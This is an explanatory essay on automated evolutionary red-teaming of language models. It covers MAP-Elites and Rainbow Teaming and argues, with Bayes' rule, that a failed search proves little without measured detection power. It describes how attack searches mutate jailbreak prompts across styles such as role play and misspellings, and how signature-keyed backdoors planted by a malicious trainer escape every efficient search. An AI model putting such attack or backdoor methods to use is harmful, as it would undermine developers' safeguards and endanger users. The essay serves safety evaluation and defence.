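# What a failed automated red-teaming search can show about model safety

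## How an evolutionary search for attacks works, and what counts as failure

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, it mostly means writing inputs that might get the model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. People first wrote these attacks by hand, and many still do, but developers and academics increasingly use programs in which a second language model writes attacks, tries them on the first, and builds on those that came closest to working.

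An automated search for attacks may find hundreds that work, or almost none. If it finds almost none, the model may be hard to attack, or the search may have been bad at attacking it. To tell which, a reader needs to know how these searches work and which experiment was run, because testers use "no attacks found" to describe several different ones.

There are two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as help with a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts against its own user, perhaps by forwarding private files. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whether the attack defeats the developer's intentions, as a jailbreak does, or the user's, as an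 injection does. The same search method can look for either kind, but a failed search for jailbreaks is no evidence about injections.

### The search loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most such attacks as the same four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores each by how the target model (the model or protected system under test) responds, selects the promising ones, and updates whatever it uses to generate the next candidates. A person revising prompts by hand follows the same steps as an algorithm that changes a prompt one word fragment at a time.

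In their own evolutionary version, a language model called the attacker model, or often the mutator, receives a selection of past attempts with feedback on each and writes a new one. A scorer, usually another language model and often called the judge, returns a written critique and a numerical score. A database stores the promising attempts, and some of them go into the attacker model's next prompt.

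The search is evolutionary because it keeps a stock of candidates. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the textbook form, which starts with a population and picks parents that score well. It varies them by changing one (mutation) or mixing two (recombination), keeps the better scorers among parents and offspring, and repeats until it meets a stopping rule. The method needs the target's outputs and a way to score them, but no access to its internals, so it suits commercial models that outsiders can reach only through a chat window or a programming interface. Researchers have used it to evolve small changes to pictures that fool image classifiers, and have since applied it to prompts and to the action sequences of tool-using agents.

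### MAP-Elites

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a search that rewards only harmfulness can keep returning to the same effective family of attacks. The usual remedy is quality-diversity search, which keeps the best attack of each kind, even when attacks of other kinds score higher.

The algorithm most red-teaming work borrows is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Their running example is robot design. Suppose an engineer wants the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight:

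1. The engineer chooses a performance measure f(x), here speed, and some features b(x), here height and weight. Cutting each feature into intervals gives a grid, the archive. Each combination of intervals is a cell.
2. The program generates a batch of random designs, measures them, and files each in the cell where its height and weight put it. If two land in the same cell, the faster one stays.
3. The program picks an occupied cell at random, copies the design in it (the parent), and changes the copy at random, sometimes mixing in parts of a second design.
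4. It measures the new design. If the matching cell is empty, or holds a slower robot, the newcomer takes the place and the old occupant goes. Otherwise the newcomer goes.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the time or the computing budget runs out.

For each cell c, the program looks for the x that maximises f(x) among all x with b(x) = c. It can't search a cell directly, because nobody knows beforehand which designs will land there. Searching all the cells together helps, because a good tall robot may descend from a short one. Mouret and Clune report evidence that this works better than a separate search for each cell.

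The score in a cell belongs to the best design the program has found, so it is a lower bound on the score of the best design that exists for that cell. Further searching can raise the score but, if the measurements are exact, can never lower it. When f measures harm, a high score shows that a harmful attack exists, while a low score is much weaker evidence that none exists.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapted MAP-Elites to prompts. Its safety experiments use a 10 by 10 archive in which each cell stores one prompt. One axis is risk category, such as violence and hate, self-harm, fraud and scams, or terrorism. The other is attack style, such as slang, role play, misspellings, emotional manipulation or historical scenarios.

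In each iteration, the program draws a parent prompt at random from the archive. For example, it might draw the prompt under criminal planning and role play, which asks for help with a crime inside a scene where the model plays a character. The program then draws a different cell as the destination, such as fraud and scams with misspellings, favouring cells whose current prompt is a weak attack as measured by Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. The attacker model, an instruction-following Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, rewrites the parent twice, once to change the subject to fraud and once to add misspellings. The program drops roughly a quarter of candidates because their wording is still too close to the parent's.

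A candidate that survives goes to the target model. The scorer, again a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, is then instructed to pick the more harmful of two replies from the target, one to the candidate and one to the prompt already in the destination cell. It does this several times, with the order swapped to cancel any preference for whichever reply comes first, and the majority vote decides which prompt occupies the cell.

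This differs from the 2015 algorithm in two ways that affect how to read the output. First, the program chooses a cell and then tells the attacker model to write a prompt for it, whereas MAP-Elites makes a design and then measures which cell it belongs in. A cell's label therefore records what the attacker model was told to write. Second, a prompt can win its cell just because the target refused it a little less firmly than the previous one, so a full archive can include prompts that the target refused. Samvelyan and colleagues count successful attacks separately, with GPT-4 and Llama Guard as raters, and define the attack success rate as the share of prompts in the archive that draw an unsafe reply.

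By that measure, with GPT-4 rating, the method reached about 92% against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B after 2,000 iterations, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Those are small, freely downloadable models from 2023 and 2024, and the figures are now out of date. Each iteration handles a batch of 16 prompts according to the paper's cost analysis, or 32 according to its list of settings, so a run generated either 32,000 or 64,000 candidates to fill 100 cells. The 92% is a share of the prompts kept in those cells, and the success rate across all candidates could be far lower. When the experimenters gave Llama 2-chat 7B a standing instruction that stressed safety, the same search reached only 51%.

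Later work has changed most of the parts. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps many prompts per cell and replaces the pairwise comparison with a numerical score. *T-MAP* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use tools, and counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the harm. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* drops the grid and groups prompts into species by how compatible their texts are. Other searches evolve programs instead of prompts.

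### Four results that all pass for "no attacks found"

In the first and simplest case, a tester runs a search from scratch against the target and finds few successful attacks. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran MAP-Elites against four generations of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. An average of 12.3% of the archived attacks on Gemma 4 drew a harmful reply, the lowest share of the four generations, compared with 33.7% for Gemma 3. Sending Gemma 4 the 400 starting requests without evolving them gave a rate of 4.6%.

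What this measures is how one particular search fared against one particular target. Change the search and the number can move a long way. On Gemma 2 9B, with one set of starting prompts, Dang and colleagues got a success rate of 2.84% from Rainbow Teaming and 89.04% from the variant of their own method that also reports one prompt per cell. They were comparing a rival with their own invention, so the size of the gap deserves some suspicion, but a tester who had run only the older method would have had a very reassuring figure for a model that another search broke easily. Luck comes into it as well. In the copyright category on Gemma 4, Mitra's three runs differed only in their random seed and gave 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%. With 36 cells per category, that is one cell, then 25, then one. (Copyright is also where the scoring is shakiest: a larger judge model upheld only five of the ten copyright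 successes it checked.)

Even a single run can yield a low or a high success rate, depending on whether it is calculated per prompt or per targeted behaviour. Samvelyan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 specific harmful behaviours, ten for each, and let the target answer every prompt four times. By Llama Guard's ratings, 66 prompts (6.6%) worked at least once. Those 66 were spread over 41 behaviours, so the success rate per behaviour was 41%.

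A different experiment replays old attacks. The tester sends the target a static attack set, a fixed list collected earlier, and finds that little or nothing works. This measures whether those inputs still succeed, much as a software team checks that old bugs have not come back. It does not measure how hard new attacks are to find, and the two results can differ greatly. Prompts that Rainbow Teaming had evolved against Mistral 7B succeeded 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B, while prompts it evolved against Llama 2-chat 7B itself succeeded 95% of the time, by the same rater. The gap is smaller in Mitra's data, where archives from the other three Gemma generations scored 1.4% to 2.8% on Gemma 4 and a fresh search scored 12.3%. Retraining a model on stored attacks opens a similar gap. Samvelyan and colleagues got the success rate of held-out stored prompts down to 0.3%, but a new search still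 reached 39%. For this reason Nasr and colleagues want testers to use adaptive attacks, which are developed against the particular defence under test. They complain that much published work on defences replays fixed lists instead.

A search can also succeed overall but leave some cells without a success. The claim is then that the model resists a particular kind of attack or refuses a particular kind of request. Gemma 4 had a success rate of zero in the category for chemical and biological harm in all three of Mitra's runs. A blank cell can have several causes, however. Mouret and Clune write that a cell may stay empty in any MAP-Elites run either because nothing that fits it exists or because the search never produced anything that does. The second happened in one of the Gemma runs, which filed no attack under the category labelled "harmful". That run therefore didn't test the model in that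 category, and the average there comes from the two other seeds.

A cell can also hold an attack that got partway. *T-MAP* sorts outcomes on its 8 by 8 archive into four levels: the agent refuses; it tries, but the tool returns an error; it completes part of the harm; it completes all of it. A search in the style of Rainbow Teaming, run against an agent built on GPT-5-mini in five tool environments, ended with refusals in 23.1% of cells and completed attacks in 32.5%. In the remaining 44% or so, the agent tried to comply but hit an error or completed only part of the harm. A tester who counts only completed attacks groups these cells with the refusals, though they are weak evidence of safety. *T-MAP*'s own method, which feeds the record of past tool calls back to the attacker model, raised the share of completed attacks to 57.8%.

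The choice of axes also limits what a failed search can show. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to models that grade the steps of a chain of reasoning, using a grid of five kinds of edit by five magnitudes, and cautions that such a grid does not cover the space of possible texts. The pattern of empty cells describes the model only along the features the tester chose, and does not show whether attacks that vary in other ways would work.

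The last case is the most likely to confuse, because the search has found attacks, but each works on only one request or a few. An attack that works across many requests is usually called a universal jailbreak. To look for one, a tester applies a single attack to a long list of forbidden requests and counts how many go through. The result shows how widely the best single attack works, whereas an archive success rate only requires each prompt to work in its own cell. If each of 100 attacks unlocks a different one of 100 forbidden requests, the archive success rate is 100%, but the best single attack works on only 1% of the list.

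Rainbow Teaming is, if anything, designed to steer away from universal attacks. Its similarity filter exists to stop the search from copying one highly effective prompt into cell after cell. Samvelyan and colleagues grant that such copying is useful for finding a "category-agnostic failure mode", but it makes the archive less varied. The absence of a universal jailbreak is more reassuring against some attackers than others. Someone who wants steady help with a long project would have to find a new attack for each question, which may well be a real obstacle, but someone who needs a single answer can manage with an attack that works once.

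## When finding nothing is evidence: the probability argument

A failed search is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the same search would have succeeded against a weak target. If it would have failed either way, the tester has learned nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a failed search should raise the probability that the target is robust.

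Let W be the hypothesis that the target has some stated weakness, for instance that an outsider can talk it into helping with fraud, and let F be the event that the search fails. Before the search, the tester gives W a prior probability P(W). Detection power, d, is the probability that the search would have found an attack if the target had the weakness, so the search misses a real weakness with probability 1 − d. Suppose too that the search never reports an attack that doesn't work, which a tester can largely ensure by reading the replies. Then the probability of the weakness after a failed search is

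$$P(W \mid F) = \frac{(1-d)\,P(W)}{(1-d)\,P(W) + 1 - P(W)}$$

The calculation is easier with odds, meaning the probability that a weakness exists divided by the probability that none does. A failed search multiplies these odds by 1 − d.

A tester who starts with a probability of 0.8 that an attack exists has odds of 4 to 1. A failed search with a power of 0.9 cuts the odds to 0.4 to 1, a probability of 0.29. A failed search with a power of 0.3 cuts them only to 2.8 to 1, a probability of 0.74. The tester could truthfully report "no attacks found" after either search, but the weaker search provides little evidence. Lowering the probability from 0.8 to 0.05 with a single failed search would require a power of about 0.987.

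The same formula applies outside language models. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, use it for a drug that has shown no toxic effects. They argue that it is acceptable to infer that the drug is safe if it has been through a legitimate test, one in which a toxic drug would have shown its effects. Logic textbooks have long listed this kind of inference as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Hahn and colleagues' version of the formula also allows for false alarms, which make a negative result slightly less reassuring than it is under the simpler formula.

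### Ten runs, and weaknesses out of reach

Repeating a search can make up for its low power. If a search has a 0.3 chance of finding a real weakness, and a tester runs it ten times independently, the probability that every run misses the weakness is 0.7 to the tenth power, about 0.028. Ten failures then lower the probability that the weakness exists from 0.8 to 0.10.

Now suppose that the method can't find half of all weaknesses, perhaps because the attacker model never writes the right sort of prompt, and that each run finds the other half 60% of the time. A single run still has a power of 0.3 (half of 0.6), so after one failure the probability that a weakness exists is 0.74, as before. But after ten failures it is 0.67, and it would still be 0.67 after a thousand. Further runs only add evidence that any weakness is one the method can't find.

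A tester can't tell from the power of a single run whether a search failed because of bad luck or because of a blind spot that every run shares. Changing the random seed helps with bad luck, and it made an enormous difference in Mitra's copyright runs on Gemma 4. It doesn't help with a shared blind spot, because each run still uses the same attacker model, scorer and archive. Ten failures by ten different methods would be much better evidence than ten failures by the same method.

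Analysts who plan searches at sea do the same calculation for each place on the map. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and searches that year and the next failed to find the wreck. French investigators then asked Stone, Keller and colleagues where to look, as they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). The team scattered 75,000 points over the possible crash area and estimated, for each point, the probability that the earlier searches would have detected wreckage there. They multiplied each point's weight by one minus that probability, then rescaled the weights so that they added up to one. Places that the ships had searched well lost weight to places they had searched badly or not at all. The resulting map guided the 2011 search, which found the wreck after about a week.

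Judging from the maps, ships listening for the flight recorders' beacons seem to have covered the crash site in 2009 and heard nothing, though it is hard to be sure. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) concludes that if the analysts had treated the area as cleared, nobody would have found the aircraft there. Treating an area as cleared amounts to setting d to 1.

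Unlike a wreck, which exists and lies in exactly one place, a model may have no weaknesses or hundreds. The ten-run example is closer to the wreck because it assumes at most one weakness, either within the search's reach or outside it. That is why the probability of an unreachable weakness rises during the search, from 0.40 to 0.67. If there may be many weaknesses, the effect of a failed search on that probability depends on whether they tend to occur together. If the training that stops the reachable attacks also stops the others, a failed search is evidence about both, and 0.67 is too high. If the developer has patched exactly the attacks that such programs tend to produce, a failed search is little evidence about the rest. Similarly, the retraining by Samvelyan and colleagues stopped stored attacks far better than new ones.

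### Two slogans

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can't be literally true if the formula is right, since a failed search with any power above zero lowers the probability of a weakness at least a little. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, sets out a short proof from the philosopher Elliott Sober. If E is finding an attack, then P(E | W) is greater than P(E | not W) exactly when P(not E | W) is smaller than P(not E | not W). So anyone who would count a successful attack as evidence of a weakness has to count a failed search as some evidence against it. Sober charitably reads the slogan as meaning that the evidence is often too weak to matter. For example, at a power of 0.01, a failed search lowers a prior of 0.8 to 0.798.

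Strevens thinks there is more truth in the slogan. His example is an expedition that looks for a fossil of a supposed intermediate species and doesn't find one. Everybody agrees that this is evidence against the species having existed, but its strength depends on how likely the expedition was to miss a fossil if the species did exist. That depends on how the creature lived, whether its bones survived and where the expedition dug, and experts can reasonably disagree about all of these. Finding a fossil would settle the matter whatever anyone thought of those odds. Similarly, a successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, however poor the search that found it, but the weight of a failed search depends entirely on the search's power to find attacks that exist, which in most cases nobody has measured.

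In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer traces the slogan to 1895, when a geologist attributed it to his colleague Dugald Bell during a dispute about ancient ice sheets. Bell didn't follow it either. Two years later he argued that the sea had never covered a stretch of country, because it would have left traces in "innumerable localities" and hadn't. The formula supports his argument, since he had a reason to think that d was high.

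Brewer believes that scientists may sometimes treat missing evidence as meaningful even when they were unlikely to find any, because doing so gives them new hypotheses to check. For instance, geologists who find no early traces of plate tectonics ask whether erosion could have destroyed them. A red team could likewise ask why its attacks failed. Having new hypotheses to check seems a good reason to run another experiment, but not to release a model.

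The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970), he derives this from a calculation about a machine at his university, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Someone who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore test only a tiny sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra advised looking inside the circuit and proving from its structure that it works.

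This remark is about proof and is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which a failed search never brings the probability of a weakness to zero unless d is exactly 1. Hillel Wayne points out exceptions to it in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has only finitely many possible inputs, a tester can try them all, and tests do show that there are no bugs on the inputs tested. Replaying a static attack set gives roughly the second kind of result, which covers only the attacks in the set. Even that result is less certain for a language model, because models usually generate text partly at random, so a prompt that failed once may work on the next attempt.

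Dijkstra wanted every multiplication to be right because nobody knows in advance which few the machine will have to perform. An attacker makes this problem worse by deliberately looking for the few inputs that fail. An evolutionary search also looks for them, so it may have useful power to detect failures where random sampling would have almost none.

### Testing without a prior

The prior of 0.8 in the example is an opinion, and some philosophers of statistics prefer not to use one. Mayo (2004), in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, holds that a test gives a good indication that an error is absent if the test did not detect the error but very probably would have if it were present. She calls such a test severe. Her approach uses detection power, as Bayes' rule does, but no prior, because she wants to know what the data show apart from people's initial opinions.

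The two approaches lead to different conclusions when the prior is low. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.05 chance of a weakness and runs a search with a power of 0.1. The search fails, and the probability drops to 0.045. If the prior was sound, the model is probably fine, but the search contributed very little to that conclusion. Mayo's later book, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), describes how a claim can be probable and still "terribly tested". A Bayesian can agree with this. But a developer who publishes only the final 0.045 hides the fact that the test was weak and that the figure depends mostly on a prior readers may not share. It therefore makes sense to publish the power, so that readers can apply their own priors.

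Mayo also sets a minimum standard. A result that agrees with a claim is "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to produce that agreement and had little or no ability to find flaws in the claim. A developer comes close to this by replaying attacks it has already trained the model to refuse and offering the result as evidence about new attacks.

Selective reporting has a similar effect. Mayo recounts how two researchers at Duke University built a model to predict which chemotherapy would help a patient and, according to a whistleblower, left out more than half of the original samples, keeping those that fitted best. A red team can do a milder version of this by accident. Suppose it runs three independent searches, each with a power of 0.3, and publishes only the least successful. The published result will contain an attack only if all three searches found one, so the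 power of the whole procedure is 0.3³, or 0.027.

### What "robust" claims

So far W has been "a weakness", but d depends on what counts as one. When a developer calls a model robust after a failed search, the word can carry any of three claims:

- No attack exists: there is no input at all that makes the target do the forbidden thing.
- No attack is affordable: such inputs may exist, but an attacker of a stated kind, with a stated budget, has no real chance of finding one.
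- Attacks are rare under this search: the tester's own program, with its own settings, seldom produces one.

A failed search measures only rarity directly. The doubt that remains there is mostly about sample size, and statisticians have standard bounds for it.

Whether an attacker with a given budget could find an attack has to be inferred from the tester's search. W becomes "an attacker with this budget could find an attack", and d becomes the probability that the tester's search succeeds whenever such an attacker would. That probability might be high if the tester has a better method and more computing time than the attacker, but it might not be if the tester ran a standard program for an afternoon and professionals will spend months attacking the target.

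Showing that no attack exists is much harder, because W now covers attacks that nobody without inside knowledge could find. For some of those attacks, every feasible search has practically zero power.

### Backdoors that no search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such attacks are possible. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company is dishonest and wants to sell applicants a way to get approved by changing the last few digits of the amount they request. The bank will test the program, so the company has to make sure the tests don't reveal the trick.

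One construction relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, anybody can check the signature with a public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The dishonest trainer takes a finished classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories, here approve and refuse) and adds a step that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the modified classifier gives whatever answer the trainer wants; otherwise, it answers as before. With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input so that it triggers the backdoor.

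Goldwasser and colleagues show that, without the key, no efficient procedure can find even a single input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof covers every efficient search strategy, so a cleverer algorithm won't help. Evolutionary search has no near misses to build on, because an almost-valid signature gets exactly the same answer as a random string. Every input to the altered classifier has an attack close to it, but if the original classifier had no weaknesses of its own, an efficient search will still find nothing. Because d is practically zero, applying Bayes' rule leaves the prior practically unchanged.

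Dijkstra's advice to open the box would partly help against this version. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the checking step from someone who reads the code, although reading it doesn't reveal an input that triggers the backdoor. For some simple networks with a single hidden layer, they also construct a backdoor that an inspector can't feasibly detect even with the weights and the training data, assuming certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. To plant it, the trainer follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

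These proofs concern classifiers and require a malicious trainer, so they give no reason to think that an honestly trained chatbot contains anything comparable. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast planted backdoors with the naturally occurring weaknesses of classifiers, which anyone may be able to exploit. But it is still invalid to infer that no attack exists because no search found one, even if the searches used more computing power. The result also complicates claims that an attack would take too much computation to carry out. The key holder needs to compute only one signature, while the attack is out of reach for everyone else, so anyone making such a claim has to specify which attackers it covers.

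One remedy they propose does not require detecting the backdoor. The user averages the classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input, which cancels any backdoor that depends on a small enough change to the input. A trainer who can make larger changes unnoticed can still defeat this remedy.

### Measuring detection power

In most of these calculations, d is a guess. Stone and colleagues say that in searches at sea, analysts often have to estimate a sensor's capability subjectively because nobody has tested it against the object they are looking for. Red teams are better placed to measure d because they can make test targets whose weaknesses they already know.

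Suppose a team makes 20 copies of a model and trains a different weakness into each, such as complying with a harmless stand-in for a forbidden request when the prompt is written in a certain style. The team then runs its usual search on every copy, with the same attacker model, scorer, starting prompts and budget, and doesn't tell the people running it what to expect. The share of copies on which the search finds the planted weakness estimates d. The team could also use older versions of the model that have jailbreaks the developer has since fixed. Repeating the search on each copy would also help to explain the misses. If some runs find a weakness and others don't, the search can find it and the misses were bad luck, but if every run misses it, the search probably can't find it.

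Twenty copies give only a rough estimate of the search's success rate. If the search succeeds on 18 of them, the estimate is 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.99. For the tester who started with a probability of 0.8, a failed search on the real target would then leave a probability anywhere from 0.05 to 0.56.

Running a second search is an easier but rougher way to check whether the first could have found the target's weaknesses. Dang and colleagues' success against Gemma 2 9B showed, in effect, that Rainbow Teaming had little power to reveal how weak that model was.

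Even a precise measurement may not carry over to the real target. The testers' ideas shaped both the planted weaknesses and the search, and the old jailbreaks are ones that somebody managed to find. The attacker model may have read about those jailbreaks during training, in which case the experiment tests its memory. Weaknesses that remain in a finished model have survived earlier rounds of testing and are likely to be harder to find than those already caught. All of these problems make the measured power too high.

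Planting can also make the estimate too low. A weakness that training has tied to one precise trigger may offer no near misses for a search to follow, while natural weaknesses often do. A team that planted signature backdoors would measure a power of zero for every existing search. Since d depends on the population of weaknesses, a tester who reports it should describe what was planted. A poor score on fair plants is easier to interpret than a good one, because a search that misses weaknesses its own operators chose is unlikely to do better on those they never thought of.

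## What the archive covers and what it leaves out

A search cannot detect an attack it never tries. Papers on quality-diversity search report coverage, which seems to address this problem. Coverage is the share of the archive's cells that hold a prompt at the end of the run, so a search that fills 97 cells of a 100-cell grid has 97% coverage.

The grid's designers chose its axes and the categories along each axis. Coverage is the share of those combinations filled by the search, not a share of all the ways to attack a model, which nobody can list. Ecologists have methods for estimating how many species a survey has missed, but coverage does not estimate how many attacks the search has missed.

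A filled cell may also hold an attack that failed. In one experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues used Rainbow Teaming to look for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B gets wrong. Their grid had ten topics, four question words (who, what, where and when) and ten question lengths. A judge model compared the target's answer with one from Llama 2-chat 70B. If the question was factual and the larger model answered it better, the program stored the question with a score of 1. If a question failed this test but its cell was empty, the program still stored it, with a score of 0.1, as material for later mutations.

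Coverage in this experiment reached 0.97, compared with 0.90 for a version of the program that wrote every question from scratch instead of reworking stored ones. The average score was also higher, at 0.91 compared with 0.79. The from-scratch version left gaps mostly among the short questions. An empty cell accepted any question that reached the judge, whether or not the target answered it correctly, so those gaps don't show how well the target answers short questions, only that the program failed to write any that fitted.

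### A full grid can hold one idea many times

Rainbow Teaming's safety experiments show that a full archive may contain little variety. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the method's similarity filter, the share of archived prompts that worked rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts grew much more alike. Their self-BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 that rises as texts share more wording, went from 0.42 to 0.79. The archive also compressed about twice as well, another sign of repetition.

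Coverage does not show whether the attacks differ, because a hundred near-copies can fill as many cells as a hundred different attacks. The categories overlap, so one prompt can count as role play in one cell and, lightly edited, as emotional manipulation in another. If a target refuses a hundred near-copies, the tester has learned little more than from one failed attack. The filter only partly solves this problem. It compares a prompt with its parent but not with the rest of the archive, and it compares wording, so the same trick in different words gets through.

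The cell labels are another weak point because they record only what the program told the attacker model to write. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this method because classifiers make mistakes and because an attacker model left to itself might neglect whole categories. They partly checked the risk labels but had no comparable check on the style labels. Llama Guard counted an attack as successful only if the reply was harmful in the category the cell was meant to cover, and by that measure 95% of the archive worked against Llama 2-chat 7B.

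Even with accurate labels, a full grid can miss whole types of attack. Rainbow Teaming's ten styles include slang and uncommon dialects but no foreign languages, although Samvelyan and colleagues mention attacks that use them when reviewing earlier work. They also left out attacks that add strings of odd characters to a request, because they considered attacks in ordinary prose easier to interpret and harder to detect. Their settings limit generated text to 256 tokens (word fragments), which excludes attacks that depend on a very long prompt.

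The search may still find an attack that is missing from the list of styles by accident, because the attacker model might include a sentence of French in a prompt that was supposed to use slang. But each cell stores a single prompt, so the search can't find an attack spread over several messages, however long it runs.

### Why a cell has no success

A cell without a successful attack often means that the target resists that kind of attack, the attacker model is bad at writing it, or the combination makes no sense. These explanations can be hard to tell apart. Rainbow Teaming's grid has a cell for cybercrime in the style of a historical scenario, which sounds impossible but can be written by setting the scene in the 1980s. If an attacker model doesn't find that solution, the combination can look impossible.

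A control run against a version of the model without its safety training would help explain a blank cell. If an attack succeeds in that cell during the control run, the combination is possible, and the attacker model can write prompts for it at least well enough to beat an easy target. If no attack succeeds, the blank in the original run is no evidence that the safety training works. The tester should also read some of the prompts filed under the cell, because a prompt labelled "misspellings" may contain none and so not test them.

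Each cell has its own detection power. If a search has a power of 0.9 in 80 cells and zero in the other 20, its average power is 0.72. A tester learns nothing from a failed search in one of those 20 cells, and can't tell from the average which cells they are.

### Keeping more prompts in each cell

RainbowPlus lets each cell hold more than one prompt. A judge model estimates the probability that the target's reply to a new prompt is unsafe, and the program keeps every prompt whose estimate exceeds 0.6. In the runs by Dang and colleagues, archives held roughly 6,400 to 10,400 prompts after 1,000 iterations, depending on the target, while their rerun of Rainbow Teaming kept 100.

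This is a hundred times as many prompts on the same grid, which doesn't necessarily mean more kinds of attack. Dang and colleagues report similar diversity for the two methods, about 0.84 on most targets, measured as one minus self-BLEU. Because self-BLEU is slow to compute on large sets, they scored only the best RainbowPlus prompt in each cell. The comparison therefore covers at most a hundred or so prompts per method, and it doesn't show how similar the thousands of other RainbowPlus prompts are to one another.

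RainbowPlus finds far more attacks than Rainbow Teaming. On Gemma 2 9B, the version of RainbowPlus that reports one prompt per cell had success rates of 66% to 91% across all six sets of starting prompts, compared with 3% to 14% for Rainbow Teaming. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the larger archive, because RainbowPlus also drafts 20 variants per iteration and scores them differently. Its runs on Gemma took 8.4 hours on average, compared with 1.2 for Rainbow Teaming.

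RainbowPlus can also produce a misleadingly low figure. Dang and colleagues tested it against 12 models on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and it did best or tied for best on nine. But on GPT-4.1 Nano it got an unsafe reply for only 6.0% of the requests, while AutoDAN-Turbo, a rival method that first refines its strategies in a warm-up phase, got one for 20.5%. Dang and colleagues suspect that the lack of a warm-up phase hurt RainbowPlus there. They also acknowledge that people still have to define the archive's axes, so it won't adapt by itself to a new kind of harm or attack.

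### Using judges to sort the prompts

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, object to defining diversity by wording, because prompts with different vocabulary may use the same trick for the same purpose. They want variety in the kind of harm and the style of attack, on a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 styles. Unlike Rainbow Teaming, their program has judge models decide where each prompt belongs. Llama Guard 3 picks the risk category from the prompt and the target's reply, and a general-purpose language model picks the style from the prompt.

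The same judgements train the attackers. Wang and colleagues use four small attacker models and improve them by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces more of what earns a reward. At each step, the program draws a risk category c and a style s and asks an attacker for a prompt x that fits both. The target gives a reply y, and the reward is

$$r(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x,y)\,\big]$$

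r(x, y) is Llama Guard's estimate of the probability that the reply is unsafe. The other two factors are the probabilities that the judges assign to the requested category and style. The expectation averages over the replies the target might give. If a prompt scores 0.9 for harm and 0.9 for category but only 0.1 for style, its reward is about 0.08, so an attacker gains little by repeating the same attack regardless of the requested style.

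With this method, coverage reached 96% on Llama 3.1 8B and 98% on both Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. GFlowNets, a training method designed to produce varied text, covered 74% to 80%. When the same judges sorted Rainbow Teaming's prompts, its coverage was 40% on Llama, 66% on Gemma and 46% on Qwen.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the new method from Wang and colleagues put prompts in cells that Rainbow Teaming had left blank, and those cells made up at least 56% of the grid. Prompts could therefore be written for those combinations, although coverage doesn't show whether the attacks worked. Rainbow Teaming most likely left the cells blank because it did not write suitable prompts. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Rainbow Teaming started from raw public prompts, while Wang and colleagues had trained their attackers on an improved set.

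Wang and colleagues also report the sum of the harm scores over all filled cells, which on Llama 3.1 8B was 102.2 for their method and 80.2 for GFlowNets. Dividing by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 0.69 for their method and 0.70 for GFlowNets, so nearly all of the gain on that target came from filling more cells rather than from higher-scoring prompts.

The grid also depends on which language model labels the styles. When a different model relabelled them, the new method's totals fell by between 2% and 10%, though it kept its lead. Wang and colleagues accept that another list of styles could change the results, and leave that test to future work. Their instructions to the attackers also require each prompt to be "strictly a one-line question" without special characters, so the 98% coverage applies only to one-line questions.

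### Attacks that take a conversation

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of what such searches can miss. The researchers asked experienced human red teamers to break four defences in conversation. All four were built on Llama 3 8B and had done well against automated attacks.

The targets had to resist 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. For each request, up to three people had 30 minutes each, without knowing what the others had tried. They used a chat interface and had no access to the model's internals. An attempt counted as a success only after approval from a human reviewer and then from GPT-4o. Li and colleagues consider the resulting figures conservative.

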